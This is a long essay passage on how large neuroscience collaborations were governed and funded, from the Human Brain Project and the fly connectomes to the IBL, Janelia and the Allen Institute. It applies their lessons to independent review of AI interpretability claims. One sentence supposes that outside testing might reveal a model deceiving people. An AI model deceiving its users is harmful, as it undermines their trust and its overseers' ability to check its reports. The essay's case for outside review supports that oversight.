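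In October 2015 the Commission and EPFL signed an agreement that set the research direction for the next seven and a half years. Dayan told Science|Business that the project had adopted a substantial part of the governance advice, which he called excellent, but that only a "minor-to-modest" part of the scientific advice had led to meaningful change. The table shows the six scientific recommendations that Pipa and colleagues list and the response to each.

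| The mediators' scientific advice | Response |
|---|---|
| Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could reach in the time it had | In late 2015, critics could not tell whether the project would rethink the simulation |
| Concentrate on fewer activities | The project narrowed its science to three areas in the last phase, from 2020 |
| Build complementary models at several scales, and platforms to run them | The project later joined its six separate platforms into EBRAINS |
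| Bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience | The board agreed to this in March 2015 |
| Reserve part of the budget for new research from outside | The project chose four new research projects in September 2015 |
| State the mission clearly and faithfully | The project adopted a new communication strategy but kept the simulation among its aims |

The four new projects received about €8 million to €9 million over two years, around a tenth of the core budget for that period. This was a real concession, but it left the allocation of most of the budget unchanged. The project was also slow to drop its original aim. Six months after the mediators had called that aim overly ambitious, the presentation to funders still listed a "working simulation of the brain" among what the project would develop.

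Looking back nine years later, Pipa and colleagues say the consortium responded to the recommendations in full. Dayan was speaking in 2015, before several of the changes, so he and the evaluators may both be largely right. But the scientific changes took a long time, which matters to anyone organizing a similar project. The board replaced the executive committee with one vote, whereas the focus on three areas came five years after the mediators asked for fewer activities.

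The reason for the difference is partly inferred. Moving power from three people to 22 gives most of the board more influence, while dropping a line of research takes money from somebody, quite possibly a board member, since the mediators had found that several members' projects benefited from the board's decisions. A larger board spreads that conflict of interest across more people without removing it. Alexandre Pouget, a neuroscientist in Geneva who had signed the letter, welcomed the new structure but said it would matter who sat on the committees.

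Nobody was clearly responsible for making the scientific changes happen, either. When Science|Business asked Marquardt whether the project should have followed more of the broader advice, he replied that he had been a mediator, not a reviewer. The open letter had called for reviewers on the steering committee to prevent this problem. Without follow-up, a review depends on the people under review to carry out the suggestions they like least.

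### What the project delivered by 2023

The project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. The EU had contributed €607 million, about a fifth more than the €500 million that the project's leaders had expected from the Commission in 2015. This can't be compared directly with the promised €1 billion, which included money from national agencies and other partners. In late 2015, some of the states due to provide much of that money had made no commitment. The mediators had already warned of financial pressure from less EU money, widening goals and reluctant national agencies, according to Research Professional News.

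The project did produce substantial work. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions wrote over 3,000 publications. They built a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, which about 1,500 people a month were using in 2024. They also opened two computers with brain-inspired hardware, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside users. According to a 2023 review carried by Redian News, the project produced maps of at least 200 brain regions and worked on brain implants to treat blindness.

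One of the most practical results came from simulating the brains of individual epilepsy patients. Researchers used each patient's own scans to build a model that estimates where seizures begin and helps surgeons decide what to remove. These models represent whole populations of neurons, which takes far less computing than simulating every cell. A clinical trial was under way when Pipa and colleagues wrote, but its results were not yet available. This work is close to what the mediators had asked for, a smaller problem with a checkable result.

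The tools and data now form EBRAINS, an online platform launched in 2019. By the end of the project, it offered more than 1,000 datasets and 250 models and had about 8,500 returning users. The project beat its targets on nine of its 15 performance indicators, especially those that counted institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. These are sensible indicators for a shared tool, but they don't measure how much anyone has learned about the brain.

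Pipa and colleagues judge the project very favourably overall. They say it had a transformative impact on several fields of research, and EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* quotes them at length. The five evaluators were outside experts, but they wrote for the Commission, which had chosen and funded the project, and the head of the responsible department wrote an enthusiastic foreword. Their more critical remarks therefore carry some weight. They write that the human brain is still not fully understood, that work linking the cellular scale to behaviour is at an early stage, and that the early quarrels continued to divide the field.

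EBRAINS has less money than the leaders of the Human Brain Project had planned. In 2015 they planned on a further €100 million for the two years after September 2023. Instead the Commission granted €38 million for a project called EBRAINS 2.0, which runs from 2024 to 2026 and is now in its last year. That is about €13 million a year, roughly a quarter of the €50 million a year budgeted for the final phase of the Human Brain Project. Pipa and colleagues thought that EBRAINS was not yet easy enough to use and would need more public money to grow.

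### Bad governance and an unreachable aim

Markram's committee was probably not the main reason the simulation is missing. The committee lasted less than a year and a half, and the project continued for more than eight years without it. If bad governance had been the main obstacle, removing it should have brought the simulation much closer. This comparison is imperfect because the reformed project also put more effort into other things, so it was no longer trying as hard to build the simulation.

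There are better reasons to think that no committee could have succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that scientists had neither a detailed connectome to guide a simulation nor biological hypotheses for it to test. Proofreading a map of all 86 billion human neurons would take about 23 million person-years at the rate Janelia's proofreaders achieved on the male fly, and human neurons are much larger than a fly's. A simulation can use rules to fill in missing connections, but checking those rules would still require data on real wiring.

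The board agreed to restore the cognitive neuroscience subproject about three weeks after it disbanded the executive committee, with the same budget, participants and overall aim. The mediators' report and the threat of a boycott also pushed the board to do this, so the change of control doesn't fully explain the decision. But cutting the subproject was plainly a choice, not something the science required. Much of the distrust that followed came from how the committee had made that choice.

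The aim and the governance may also have encouraged each other. If the product is one simulation that combines everybody's data, it seems natural to put one person with a clear vision in charge. The competition favoured such a vision because it sounded better than a collection of useful databases. The graphene flagship, chosen in the same competition, caused little controversy, but it had both a more open structure and a more practical aim, so it's unclear which of these made the difference.

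The US government's BRAIN Initiative met similar scepticism in 2013. Its organizers put it on hold, appointed 15 brain experts and spent a year discussing the plan in public workshops. The resulting programme develops tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, and many teams compete for its grants. Scientific American attributes much of the programme's better start to this openness. Discussing a plan for a year takes less work than rewriting a project after 112 institutions have joined it.

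Concentrated control doesn't always cause problems. A single institute paid for the fly connectome and employed the core team, but other scientists could check the map against the images. Separating the roles matters most when outsiders can't easily tell whether the work succeeded, but it also matters when the leaders divide money among laboratories that compete with their own.

### The same tests for AI companies

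Most research on the best-known private models takes place inside the companies that built them. None of the Human Brain Project's critics discussed this, so the comparison is an inference, but the mediators' test of checking who holds each role is easy to apply.

| Role | Human Brain Project in 2014 | Interpretability inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Executive committee of three | The company |
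| Dividing the money | A board that the same three controlled | The company |
| Doing the work | 112 institutions, including the leaders' own | The company's researchers |
| Judging the results | Advisory boards that included Markram, and a Commission panel whose members were secret | The same researchers, and outsiders if the company gives them access |

Anthropic's researchers both chose the prompts and judged the results in their work on attribution graphs. This was acceptable because the company was spending its own money and the researchers were open about how often the method failed to satisfy them. The Human Brain Project owed outsiders more because it was spending public money and claimed to act for a whole scientific community.

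If the company uses interpretability to argue that a model is safe to release, customers and governments have to rely on a judgement they can't check, made by an organization that will earn more if it judges the model safe. The mediators' objection then applies almost word for word.

A company could reasonably keep some of the roles. Its researchers know the model best and should probably do most of the work. It is also entitled to choose questions that help it build better products. Outsiders need to control the judging and at least part of the choice of what to judge, because what a success rate means depends on both.

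Suppose a company studies 100 behaviours and finds a convincing explanation for 25 of them, and outside testers would confirm 20 of those explanations. If the company picks the behaviours for the test, it will submit the 25 it can explain, and the testers will report that 80% of its explanations are correct. If the testers draw from all 100, they will report that the company can correctly explain 20%. Both figures are true, but a regulator can learn how much of the model's behaviour the company understands only from the second, and even that figure depends on who wrote the list of 100.

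A company worried about exposing trade secrets could keep the model on its own computers during a review, but secrecy about the reviewers or their conclusions is harder to justify. The Commission's panel of early 2015 worked in secret, and Scientific American found its report much less explicit about the governance problems than the one the mediators published days later. This is only one comparison, and the two groups had different instructions. Still, a company that wants outsiders to trust a review should publish the reviewers' names and their full findings, except for details that would be dangerous to release.

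The 18 investigators who lost their place in 2014 had joined on the basis of one plan, which the leaders changed within months. University laboratories that depend on a company's model face a similar risk. After a laboratory has spent two years studying a model, the company could withdraw it or lose interest in the topic. Before starting, the partners should agree on how long access will last, how much notice the company must give, and who votes on a change of scope.

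### Independent review in 2026

In 2026, how much outsiders can scrutinize interpretability research depends mainly on whether the model is public. Researchers who doubt a claim about an open-weight model can check it without asking permission, as users of the fly connectome can, so formal governance matters much less.

When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can test only part of an explanation of how the model works. In the Dallas example, if the public can use the model, a sceptic can ask it about hundreds of other cities and see whether its mistakes fit the proposed mechanism. But only someone with access to the model's internal activity can repeat the decisive step of swapping the Texas features for California ones. Running the same method on an open-weight model can show that the method works in general, but not that the company interpreted its own model correctly.

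Peer review is of limited help because referees normally work from the paper. They can find a weak argument or a missing control, but they don't normally rerun experiments on a private model. Anthropic published both *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on its own website rather than in a journal.

Two outside organizations, the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, test companies' advanced models directly, sometimes before release. Their published tests mostly measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Such a test might reveal that a model deceives people in certain situations, but it would not by itself show whether the company's explanation of the cause is right. To check that, reviewers would need to choose their own inputs, switch features on and off, and see the explanations that failed as well as those the company published.

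The reviewers would also need some protection from the company. Reviewers who rely on the company for access have a reason to soften a harsh report, since the company could refuse to let them back in. Being paid by the company creates the same pressure. A funder could remove much of this pressure by paying the reviewers directly and requiring the company to agree, before the first review begins, to a second one on a fixed date. The second review would also let the reviewers check whether the company had acted on the advice it liked least.

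## Choosing between one site and many laboratories

The organizer of a large project has to decide who does the work and whether they should all belong to one institution. In 2019 Plaza described this choice as a trade-off. A centrally managed team at one site keeps a common purpose and runs efficiently, but providing every technology in-house is expensive, and an inward-looking team can run short of new ideas. A loose group of laboratories costs less and is more flexible, but it is harder to run. The less the laboratories' goals overlap, the more each one works for itself.

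Plaza gave no figures, and he was explaining the merits of his own team, which he presented as a mix of the two forms. Three projects that divided their work among many institutions give some evidence about whether he was right.

### FlyWire and the neurons nobody chose

FlyWire, the map of a whole female fly brain, began after Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung of Princeton University saw another team's electron microscope images in a 2018 paper, according to The Transmitter's *The last two-author neuroscience paper?* (2025). The images were in the public domain, so FlyWire didn't need its own microscope. The Princeton group aligned and segmented them again, built an online system where people in different places could proofread the same brain, and invited other fly laboratories to join.

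*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* explains that these laboratories began with the neurons they were interested in. Plaza worried about this drift, but FlyWire made good use of it. A laboratory that studies taste needs accurate taste neurons for its own papers, so it has a reason to correct them even if the project pays it nothing, and every other laboratory then has the corrected neurons too. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge later proofread most of the remaining neurons, with help from volunteers.

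Proofreading FlyWire's map of the female fruit fly brain, which has 139,255 neurons, took an estimated 33 person-years. That is about 28 minutes per neuron, compared with 32 minutes for Janelia's map of the male. Both teams stopped with fewer than half of the connections complete, though they measured completeness slightly differently. Their images and software also differed, so the four-minute difference means little. But dividing the proofreading among many laboratories evidently did not waste much labour.

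One reason is that the work divided easily. A person in Cambridge could correct one neuron without waiting for a person in Seoul to finish another. The laboratories also had experts whom a central team would have struggled to hire. FlyWire's members, many of them specialists in particular brain regions, contributed 133,700 labels covering 114,209 neurons.

FlyWire built on earlier work, however. Besides the images, it used other groups' software predictions of synapses. It also started its cell typing from Janelia's half-brain map, which a single institution had paid for. FlyWire is good evidence that many laboratories can proofread and label a brain together, but much weaker evidence that they could have built the whole process from nothing.

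### MICrONS and a funder that set the goal

To make MICrONS, the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, several institutions had to complete their stages in order. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the activity of neurons in a living mouse, the Allen Institute sliced and imaged the same piece of brain, and Seung's group at Princeton led the reconstruction. The Princeton group could not have made up for poor slices by working harder.

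The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for MICrONS. Plaza describes the project as mostly a group of separately funded laboratories, with some central governance to define a common goal and keep them working toward it.

A funder that pays every laboratory is well placed to keep them to a shared plan, because it can stop paying one that drifts. The Human Brain Project had much less control over its partnering projects, which were supposed to bring their own money. The MICrONS teams published their main results in *Nature* in April 2025. Their success shows that separate institutions can complete a sequence of dependent steps, but not how much the funder's supervision contributed.

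### Getting mice in ten laboratories to behave alike

Some of the Human Brain Project's critics wanted a collaboration run by its own members. The Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience in a Global Era* summarizes a plan that Zachary Mainen, Alexandre Pouget and Michael Häusser published in 2016. They proposed starting small, studying a single behaviour, and choosing a goal ambitious but reachable within about ten years.

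The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) began with 21 laboratories and later had 22. Half do experiments and half develop theories. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan to record from the whole mouse brain during one task, with at least two laboratories recording each location so that they could compare results before combining them.

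Choosing the task caused heated arguments. According to the Simons Foundation's *Building a New Model for Neuroscience Research*, theorists wanted a complex task that would give them rich data, while experimentalists wanted one that a dozen laboratories could teach to mice. They compromised on a task in which a mouse sees a striped pattern on its left or right and turns a wheel to report the side. The pattern is sometimes faint, and one side may be more likely than the other for a while, so the mouse has to combine what it sees with what happened recently.

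The first laboratories to try the task got very different results. A working group listed about 50 possible causes, including temperature, humidity, the age of the mice and the protein in their food, and spent six months standardizing them. Inês Laranjeira, then a technician, noticed that laboratories were feeding their mice different diets and insisted on identical food. The problems went away, although the group had changed several other things at the same time. Eventually, an algorithm could not identify from the data which laboratory had collected them.

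The recordings took longer. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reported the main result almost eight years after the founding paper. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which reuses the data, the recordings cover 279 brain areas in 139 mice and were made in 12 laboratories.

Interpretability researchers who share an open-weight model could skip much of this preparation, but they would still have to agree on how to analyse it. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* reports that applying different methods and metrics to the same IBL data can meaningfully change the results and how they are interpreted. Two groups that study the same language model with different sparse autoencoders should expect the same problem.

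Every IBL experiment includes a recording from one agreed site in the brain, so researchers can measure how much the laboratories differ. An interpretability consortium could copy this check by asking every group to analyse one agreed behaviour alongside its own. If the groups disagreed about that behaviour, they would know not to combine their other results yet.

### Decisions by consent

The IBL makes decisions by consent. A proposal passes unless someone objects, and a member may object only on the grounds that it could harm the collaboration. Suppose someone proposes that every laboratory buy a new camera. Members can't object merely because they prefer the old one, but if one of them shows that the new recordings would not be comparable with the old ones, that member can hold up the proposal until the group deals with the problem. Consent is easier to achieve than unanimous support,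 and it protects a minority with a good argument better than a majority vote does.

Deciding by consent protects only the people who take part in the decision. Early on, Olivier Winter, a programmer who had come to the IBL from the oil industry, was not part of the leadership's discussions of software and data analysis. When researchers had trouble synchronizing the cameras with the rest of the equipment, the heads of the laboratories did not treat the problem as urgent, but Winter recognized that it was corrupting the data. The IBL later gave staff and junior researchers their own voting representatives.

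These changes helped but did not make everyone equally influential. In the Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science*, which discusses the lessons that IBL members published in 2026, founding member Anne Churchland says the collaboration still needs to stop a few loud, opinionated people from overshadowing the rest. Shared control also involves many rules. The International Brain Laboratory's *Policies* lists more than a dozen documents on matters such as authorship, mentorship, membership and conflict resolution.

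We can't tell how much consent-based governance contributed to the IBL's results, because no similar consortium attempted the same map under a conventional director. But the IBL does show that 22 heads of laboratories, each used to making the final decisions, can share control for years and still finish a demanding project.

### Engineers and bad data

*20 Lessons in Team Science*, written by IBL members, lists a professional core staff, along with shared governance, as a major reason the IBL met its goals. This staff includes research software engineers, who build and maintain the programs the scientists use. The IBL started with three engineers and now has about nine.

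In an ordinary neuroscience laboratory, each scientist can write scripts for their own data, but this fails when ten or more laboratories send recordings to the same database. In *A conversation with research software engineers at the International Brain Laboratory* (Faulkner and Wells, 2025), Faulkner, who began programming seriously only during her doctorate, says that writing code that works across large and diverse datasets is one of the hardest parts of the job.

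The IBL found that even popular analysis tools failed on some of its recordings, and that the failures became visible only when its engineers ran the tools on a large scale. In response, the engineers built test sets that covered the full variety of recordings and divided the software into parts they could test separately.

The IBL also runs dozens of automatic checks on its data, but they missed a fault that dropped a few milliseconds of data every second. A person found it by looking at the recordings. If the loss were three milliseconds per second and the software closed the gaps, the recording would be almost 11 seconds out of step after an hour, and a scientist would match a neuron's response to the wrong picture.

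Dan Birman, a former IBL postdoc, concludes that experimenters should see their raw data during the recording or right after it. An interpretability team could do the same by having a researcher read some of the texts that activate each new batch of features before anyone builds on those features.

Some problems are easier to solve with everyone in the same room. Gercek (2019), in *Herding Cats for Effective Neuroscience Collaboration Across Continents*, describes an IBL meeting at which scattered collaborators got a great deal done in a short time, but he adds that the data must be clean and already in the shared system when people arrive. Somebody therefore has to spend months preparing for a productive week together.

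The IBL is becoming a central team that supports outside projects. According to IBL Core's *History*, the collaboration first made one shared map, then moved on to a wider set of projects led by individual investigators, and engineering became central to both. FlyWire also depended on central teams to finish its map. Both consortia needed people whose main job was the shared project, so an organizer who chooses many laboratories to avoid paying for a central staff will probably need one anyway.

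### Credit when a paper has 46 authors

Many people in a consortium depend on their publications to get their next job. In academic biology, the first author is usually the person who led the work, and the last is the head of the laboratory. A hiring committee can learn very little from the order about the people in between.

The average number of authors on a paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience* rose from 3.9 in 1996 to 6.3 in 2023, and in *Neuron* from about 4.6 to 8.6, according to The Transmitter. FlyWire's main paper has 46 named authors. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, argues that long author lists spread out responsibility for a paper's claims, which makes it hard for readers to know whose work they are reading.

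FlyWire's website names all 292 people who made a significant number of corrections or labelled a cell, including volunteers, but the project required more for authorship. Dorkenwald became first author because he co-developed the proofreading system and helped to lead the community.

Publishers have tried to make contributions more visible. A standard list called CRediT, launched in 2014, divides research into 14 roles, such as data curation and writing. *Open Science 2.0* reports that dozens of publishers have adopted it. The IBL went further by adding a table to its large shared papers that shows the kinds of work each contributor did, with darker squares for larger contributions. The consortium is listed as first author on these papers, followed by the contributors in alphabetical order. After some pressure from the IBL, the journal *eLife* changed its policy so that it could print the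 table.

The table gives a hiring committee much better information than the order of names, but committees don't necessarily use it. Hannah Bayer, the IBL's former executive director, says that interviewers still do not see a postdoc with many dark squares as sufficiently independent. Birman thinks employers should start with what each person did. Until employers do that, a young scientist takes a risk by spending years on shared work.

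The IBL's other remedy works within the existing hiring system. Postdocs contribute to the shared map and also lead personal projects, which produce papers with a conventional first author. The founders planned this from the start. The personal projects take some of the postdocs' time away from the consortium's work, but they benefit from its shared data and tools. The first few alumni went on to faculty positions, which is encouraging, but they are too few to show that the arrangement works.

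Interpretability projects that include doctoral students will have the same difficulty. A company may find it easier to assign someone to check labels for six months, since its employees' pay and promotion need not depend on first-author papers. A partnership between a company and a university should therefore settle authorship before the work begins, because being the twentieth name on a paper could hurt a student much more than an employee.

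### Team size and new ideas

Another objection to big projects is that they produce fewer new ideas. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, who analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to disrupt existing work, while large teams tended to develop it.

Their measure looks at what later papers cite. For any paper, it is:

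disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A paper's score is (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. A paper with A = 6, B = 2 and C = 2 scores (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4, which suggests that people now cite it in place of the work before it. If A were 2 and B were 6, the score would be −0.4, which suggests that the paper added to a line of work that people still cite.

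Wu, Wang and Evans found that most of the difference in scores between small and large teams remained when they followed the same people between them, and that topic and research design explained only a small part. This makes it less likely that large teams score lower only because they attract different people or study different topics, though people may also join large teams when an idea needs development.

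Later critics have questioned the measure. If a database is missing a paper's list of references, B and C are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A long list of references gives later papers more chances to count toward B or C, so teams that cite more work can appear less disruptive for that reason alone.

The measure also suits some kinds of research better than others. A connectome is meant to help researchers who still cite earlier work on the same neurons, so it could score low and still be what its funder wanted. The finding is a better argument against giving all the money to large teams than against funding a large team to make a map.

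Neuroscientists mostly seem to agree. The Transmitter published the views of ten of them on big and small science. Several wanted both, and none wanted large teams to become the main form of research. Michael Stryker, who has been closely involved with the Allen Institute almost since its founding, thought big science should make up no more than 10% of the overall effort. Joshua Sanes, a professor emeritus at Harvard, wanted more funding for big science but said the best ideas come from small science. Ten people are far too few to represent the field, and most scientists who run small laboratories have an interest in the answer.

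In *From the BRAIN Director*, Ngai accepts that a fixed budget forces a trade-off and that a large team can't always pursue an unexpected finding. He argues that large projects also benefit small laboratories, which use their tools and data. This is true of the fly connectome and the Allen surveys, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on large projects and how much on small laboratories. Fairhall had suggested a more useful division of work in 2016. She expected small groups to remain better at working out an initial idea, and saw an opportunity for large teams to improve new technology and standardize procedures.

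Some areas of interpretability are further along than others. Researchers still disagree about what to count as a unit, and by Fairhall's reasoning that question is suited to several small groups with competing ideas. Training a large set of autoencoders by an established method, or checking a million labels, is a job for a bigger team.

### Interpretability inside companies and between them

Anthropic's work on attribution graphs is the closest thing in interpretability to a single-site project. The same organization trained Claude, built the substitute model, wrote the software and interpreted the graphs. A researcher who finds a fault in the software can ask a colleague to fix it that day, and nobody needs permission to examine the model. Plaza's warning about inward focus also applies, because people in a company who all use the same method every day can easily forget what it leaves out.

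Several organizations have collaborated on interpretability research using open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led development of its public circuit-tracing software, together with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, EleutherAI and Goodfire published a joint account of efforts to replicate and extend the circuit-tracing method.

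This was a much looser arrangement than the IBL. The neuroscientist Richard Tsien has described something similar as "medium science", in which several laboratories each do small science but talk to one another often. The interpretability groups shared methods and compared findings without committing to years of work on one map. That suited a method only a few months old, because each group could try a different variation and drop it if it failed.

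Loose cooperation is less suitable for covering a whole model, because no participant has to explain behaviours that don't interest them. Competing companies also have a reason to share only their older methods. Janelia and Google avoided this conflict because they did not compete to sell anything based on their map. Two AI companies might still cooperate on finding signs of deception, since both could benefit from better tests, but they would probably find it harder to share a discovery that made their models more capable.

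### Which form suits which work

Work belongs at one site when its steps depend closely on one another and change often. FlyEM's microscopes, segmentation and proofreading tools improved together, and people working on one had to know what had changed in the others. Developing a new kind of feature is similar, because a change in training can alter every label and graph that follows. Work that needs a private model's internal activity also has to stay with the company that owns the model, or with people the company admits.

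Many laboratories are better than one site when the work divides into pieces that people can finish separately, and when the laboratories want some of those pieces for their own research. They also help when a result needs independent confirmation. The IBL showed that its task worked in ten laboratories, which it could not have done at a single site. If the pieces have to fit together in a fixed order, as in MICrONS, someone who controls the funding should be able to hold each laboratory to its part.

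A project can use both forms at different stages. One team could train the features for an open-weight model, and outside laboratories could then explain the behaviours they cared about. Whether this saves the central team labour depends on how many behaviours the laboratories take and how much help they need. Suppose the project wants to explain 300 behaviours at 12 hours each, and outside laboratories take 120 of them, contributing 1,440 hours. Training those laboratories and checking their work might take the central team three hours per behaviour, or 360 hours, saving it 1,080. If it took 12 hours per behaviour, the team would save nothing, though the project might still gain expertise and independent checks.

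The central team would have to explain the other 180 behaviours, which would take 2,160 hours. Before hiring anyone, an organizer can estimate how many behaviours will be left to the central team by publishing the list and asking laboratories to sign up. Some laboratories will withdraw or fall behind, so the central team should be large enough to explain more than the behaviours nobody chose.

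## Securing money and jobs for the length of the project

A central team is useful only if it stays together until the work is done. FlyEM started in 2008 and published its map of the male fly in 2026, so its staff needed 18 years of funding. Most research grants are far shorter. In The Scientist's *Janelia Farm staffing up*, Rubin said that a laboratory on a typical grant has to produce something within three to five years, whereas at Janelia it might take five years just to find out whether a project was going in the right direction.

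Janelia can wait for results because a single funder, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), pays for all of its research. But HHMI can also change its plans, as Janelia's scientists learned in 2026.

### Janelia closes two programmes early

In June 2026 Janelia announced two new projects, one to image the whole brain of Danionella, a small transparent fish, and one to build an AI tool that helps scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that Janelia was also closing two research programmes and phasing out its work on rodents.

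Janelia had planned to fund each programme for 15 years, but Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience had run for seven and 4D Cellular Physiology for four. Six to eight rodent laboratories now have about three years to finish their projects and find new positions, and each will get an extra $1 million to help it move. Janelia offered some other laboratories the chance to join the new projects instead.

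A 2019 notice, FEMS's *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus*, invited scientists to compete to lead a new research area and promised 15 years of support and about $250 million, or nearly $17 million a year. If spending were even, a programme that closed after seven years would receive about $117 million.

### What the departing scientists object to

Janelia's group leaders run small laboratories. They can't earn tenure, and Janelia bars them from outside funding. In return, they don't have to teach or publish often. A recent Janelia advertisement offers a job for up to ten years, with a review after five, and funding for two scientists in the first five years and four after that. A rodent researcher who joined on those terms in 2024 would have to leave in about 2029, when the laboratory was due to double in size.

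One group leader told McMurray that four or five years is enough to set up the experiments but not to turn them into papers that other employers would recognize. The group leader also worried about competing for university jobs without the early-career grants that other applicants have. A scientist in the other programme no longer trusts HHMI. Both spoke anonymously, and two people can't represent everyone affected, but their complaint follows from the terms of employment. Janelia asked for slow, risky work, barred outside funding, and then withdrew its own funding before the work was likely to be finished.

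The departing group leaders at Janelia had not been promised permanent jobs. Rubin and O'Shea wrote in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019) that nearly all of the campus's scientists would eventually move elsewhere. But the group leaders had planned on having more time there before they left.

### The leadership's reasons

Rubin called the scientists in both programmes "first-rate" but said their work failed Janelia's test of whether the research would happen if Janelia didn't do it. Many universities study mice, but very few study Danionella, a fish that stays transparent as an adult, which lets researchers image its brain under a microscope while it courts or swims in a school.

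Janelia's *Danionella* project is still a gamble. According to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026), Janelia expects the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. Its scientists have monitored larval zebrafish, which have about 80,000 neurons, whereas an adult *Danionella* has about 650,000. O'Shea, HHMI's president, would be "ecstatic" to understand one complex behaviour in ten years. Hamilton reports in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies* that Rubin accepts the project may fail. Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, objected to spending so much on a niche topic of uncertain value when money is scarce.

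In 2019, Rubin and O'Shea gave two reasons for Janelia to leave a field. If it succeeded, other funders would take over, and if it made no progress, it should perhaps concede defeat. But they also argued that nobody can recognize the right moment to leave as it happens, which was partly why they chose a fixed term. In 2026 the leadership made the kind of judgement about when to leave that the fixed term was meant to replace.

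That judgement may still be correct. Keeping a programme for another eight or eleven years only because it was planned could waste a lot of money. A promise of five years, with two possible extensions and published criteria for each, would have given the leadership the same freedom and let applicants know how much risk they were taking.

### The Allen Institute after its founder

A patron can also die before a project ends. In 2012 Paul Allen added $300 million to his founding gift for the ten-year programme on the cortex, bringing his total commitment to $500 million, as Associated Press' *Paul Allen puts $300M in brain institute expansion* (2012) reports. He died in October 2018, according to Connecticut Public's *After Paul Allen Co-Founded Microsoft, He Changed Brain Science Forever* (2018), when the programme had about four years left.

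The programme ran its full ten years. The institute then adopted a 16-year plan under which its brain science division would study only cell types and their connections, while the observatory moved to a separate programme, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute reorganizes brain science division*.

Allen had directed that the proceeds of his estate go to philanthropy, and in 2025 the estate launched the Fund for Science and Technology with a $3.1 billion endowment. Halverson reports in *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants* that the fund planned to give at least $500 million over four years. Ordinary investment returns could replace $125 million a year, about 4% of the endowment, so the fund could support research for decades.

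However, it doesn't have to support the same research. In June 2026 the Allen Institute announced a $400 million effort to develop gene therapies for brain diseases. The fund is providing half of the money, and the family of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos is providing $100 million. The institute formed the new unit from its brain science division. GeekWire's *Allen Institute's big new bet* describes this as the first time the institute has made treating disease its goal. The commitment runs for 14 years, at least three times as long as most grants. In September the fund also backed an effort to design new biological molecules with AI. That effort will bring the institute $46.1 million and last at least five years, according to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026).

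Ed Lein, who directs the disease programme, joined the institute in 2004 and thinks it is now fulfilling Allen's larger ambitions. The maps made the disease research possible, so it is a sensible next step. But anyone who wants to keep measuring how neurons respond to pictures can't assume that a rich institute will keep paying for the measurements.

### When public money runs out

Governments can support long projects too. The Blue Brain Project, Markram's simulation effort at EPFL, relied mainly on Swiss public money and ran from 2005 until the end of 2024. It outlasted the Human Brain Project, which after its reforms had to reapply for money every two years. When Blue Brain closed, a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software, but the staff's jobs at EPFL were harder to preserve.

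The US BRAIN Initiative has continued with much less money. Congress gave the NIH about $680 million for it in the 2023 fiscal year, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The drop was predictable because a 2016 law had fixed part of the funding in advance for each year up to 2026, and those payments were shrinking. Congress didn't add enough regular funding to make up for the drop. Knowing when funding will end helps a project only if someone is responsible for finding the next grant.

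The cuts matter for the mouse connectome because the BRAIN Initiative pays for the pilots. Payne's lowest estimate for the whole map, about $8.1 billion, is 25 times the initiative's 2025 budget. Other federal grants are also scarcer. In 2025, the NIH issued 24% fewer new grants than its ten-year average, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) issued 25% fewer, according to R&D World's *HHS instability is testing America's hold on scientific leadership* (2026). Lein told GeekWire that the Allen Institute could continue without NIH funding but couldn't do as much.

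### One patron or several

The fly connectome is a good argument for a single patron, though it is subject to survivorship bias. FlyEM spent years on methods before it could map even half a brain, and a series of committees might well have stopped funding it. But people remember the project because its patron stayed, and patrons who left early have fewer famous results.

Relying on one patron isn't necessarily safer than relying on a series of grants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patron has a 5% chance each year of losing interest. The chance that it will still be paying after 18 years is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. A project that depends on four-year grants has to renew four times in the same period. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the project's chance of surviving is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A patron therefore has to be very steady to do better than a fairly reliable series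 of grants.

Staff funded by a grant know when it ends, so they can look for jobs or more money beforehand. With a patron, they don't have to apply for grants, but the patron could change priorities in any year.

Having several funders makes a project more likely to lose part of its money but less likely to lose all of it. If three funders each pay a third and one leaves, the team has to shrink but can keep working. Having several funders also means more reporting, and the funders sometimes want different things. The arrangement works best for tasks such as proofreading, which a team can still do usefully at two-thirds of its size. It works less well for a microscope facility that needs a minimum crew.

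### Protecting people and results

Notice periods should depend on how long the work takes to produce something a scientist can show an employer. Three years' notice is generous for someone who is already writing papers, but much less so for someone who has just finished building the equipment. According to HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*, the investigators it supports at universities can request a phase-out of up to five years if they have passed at least two reviews.

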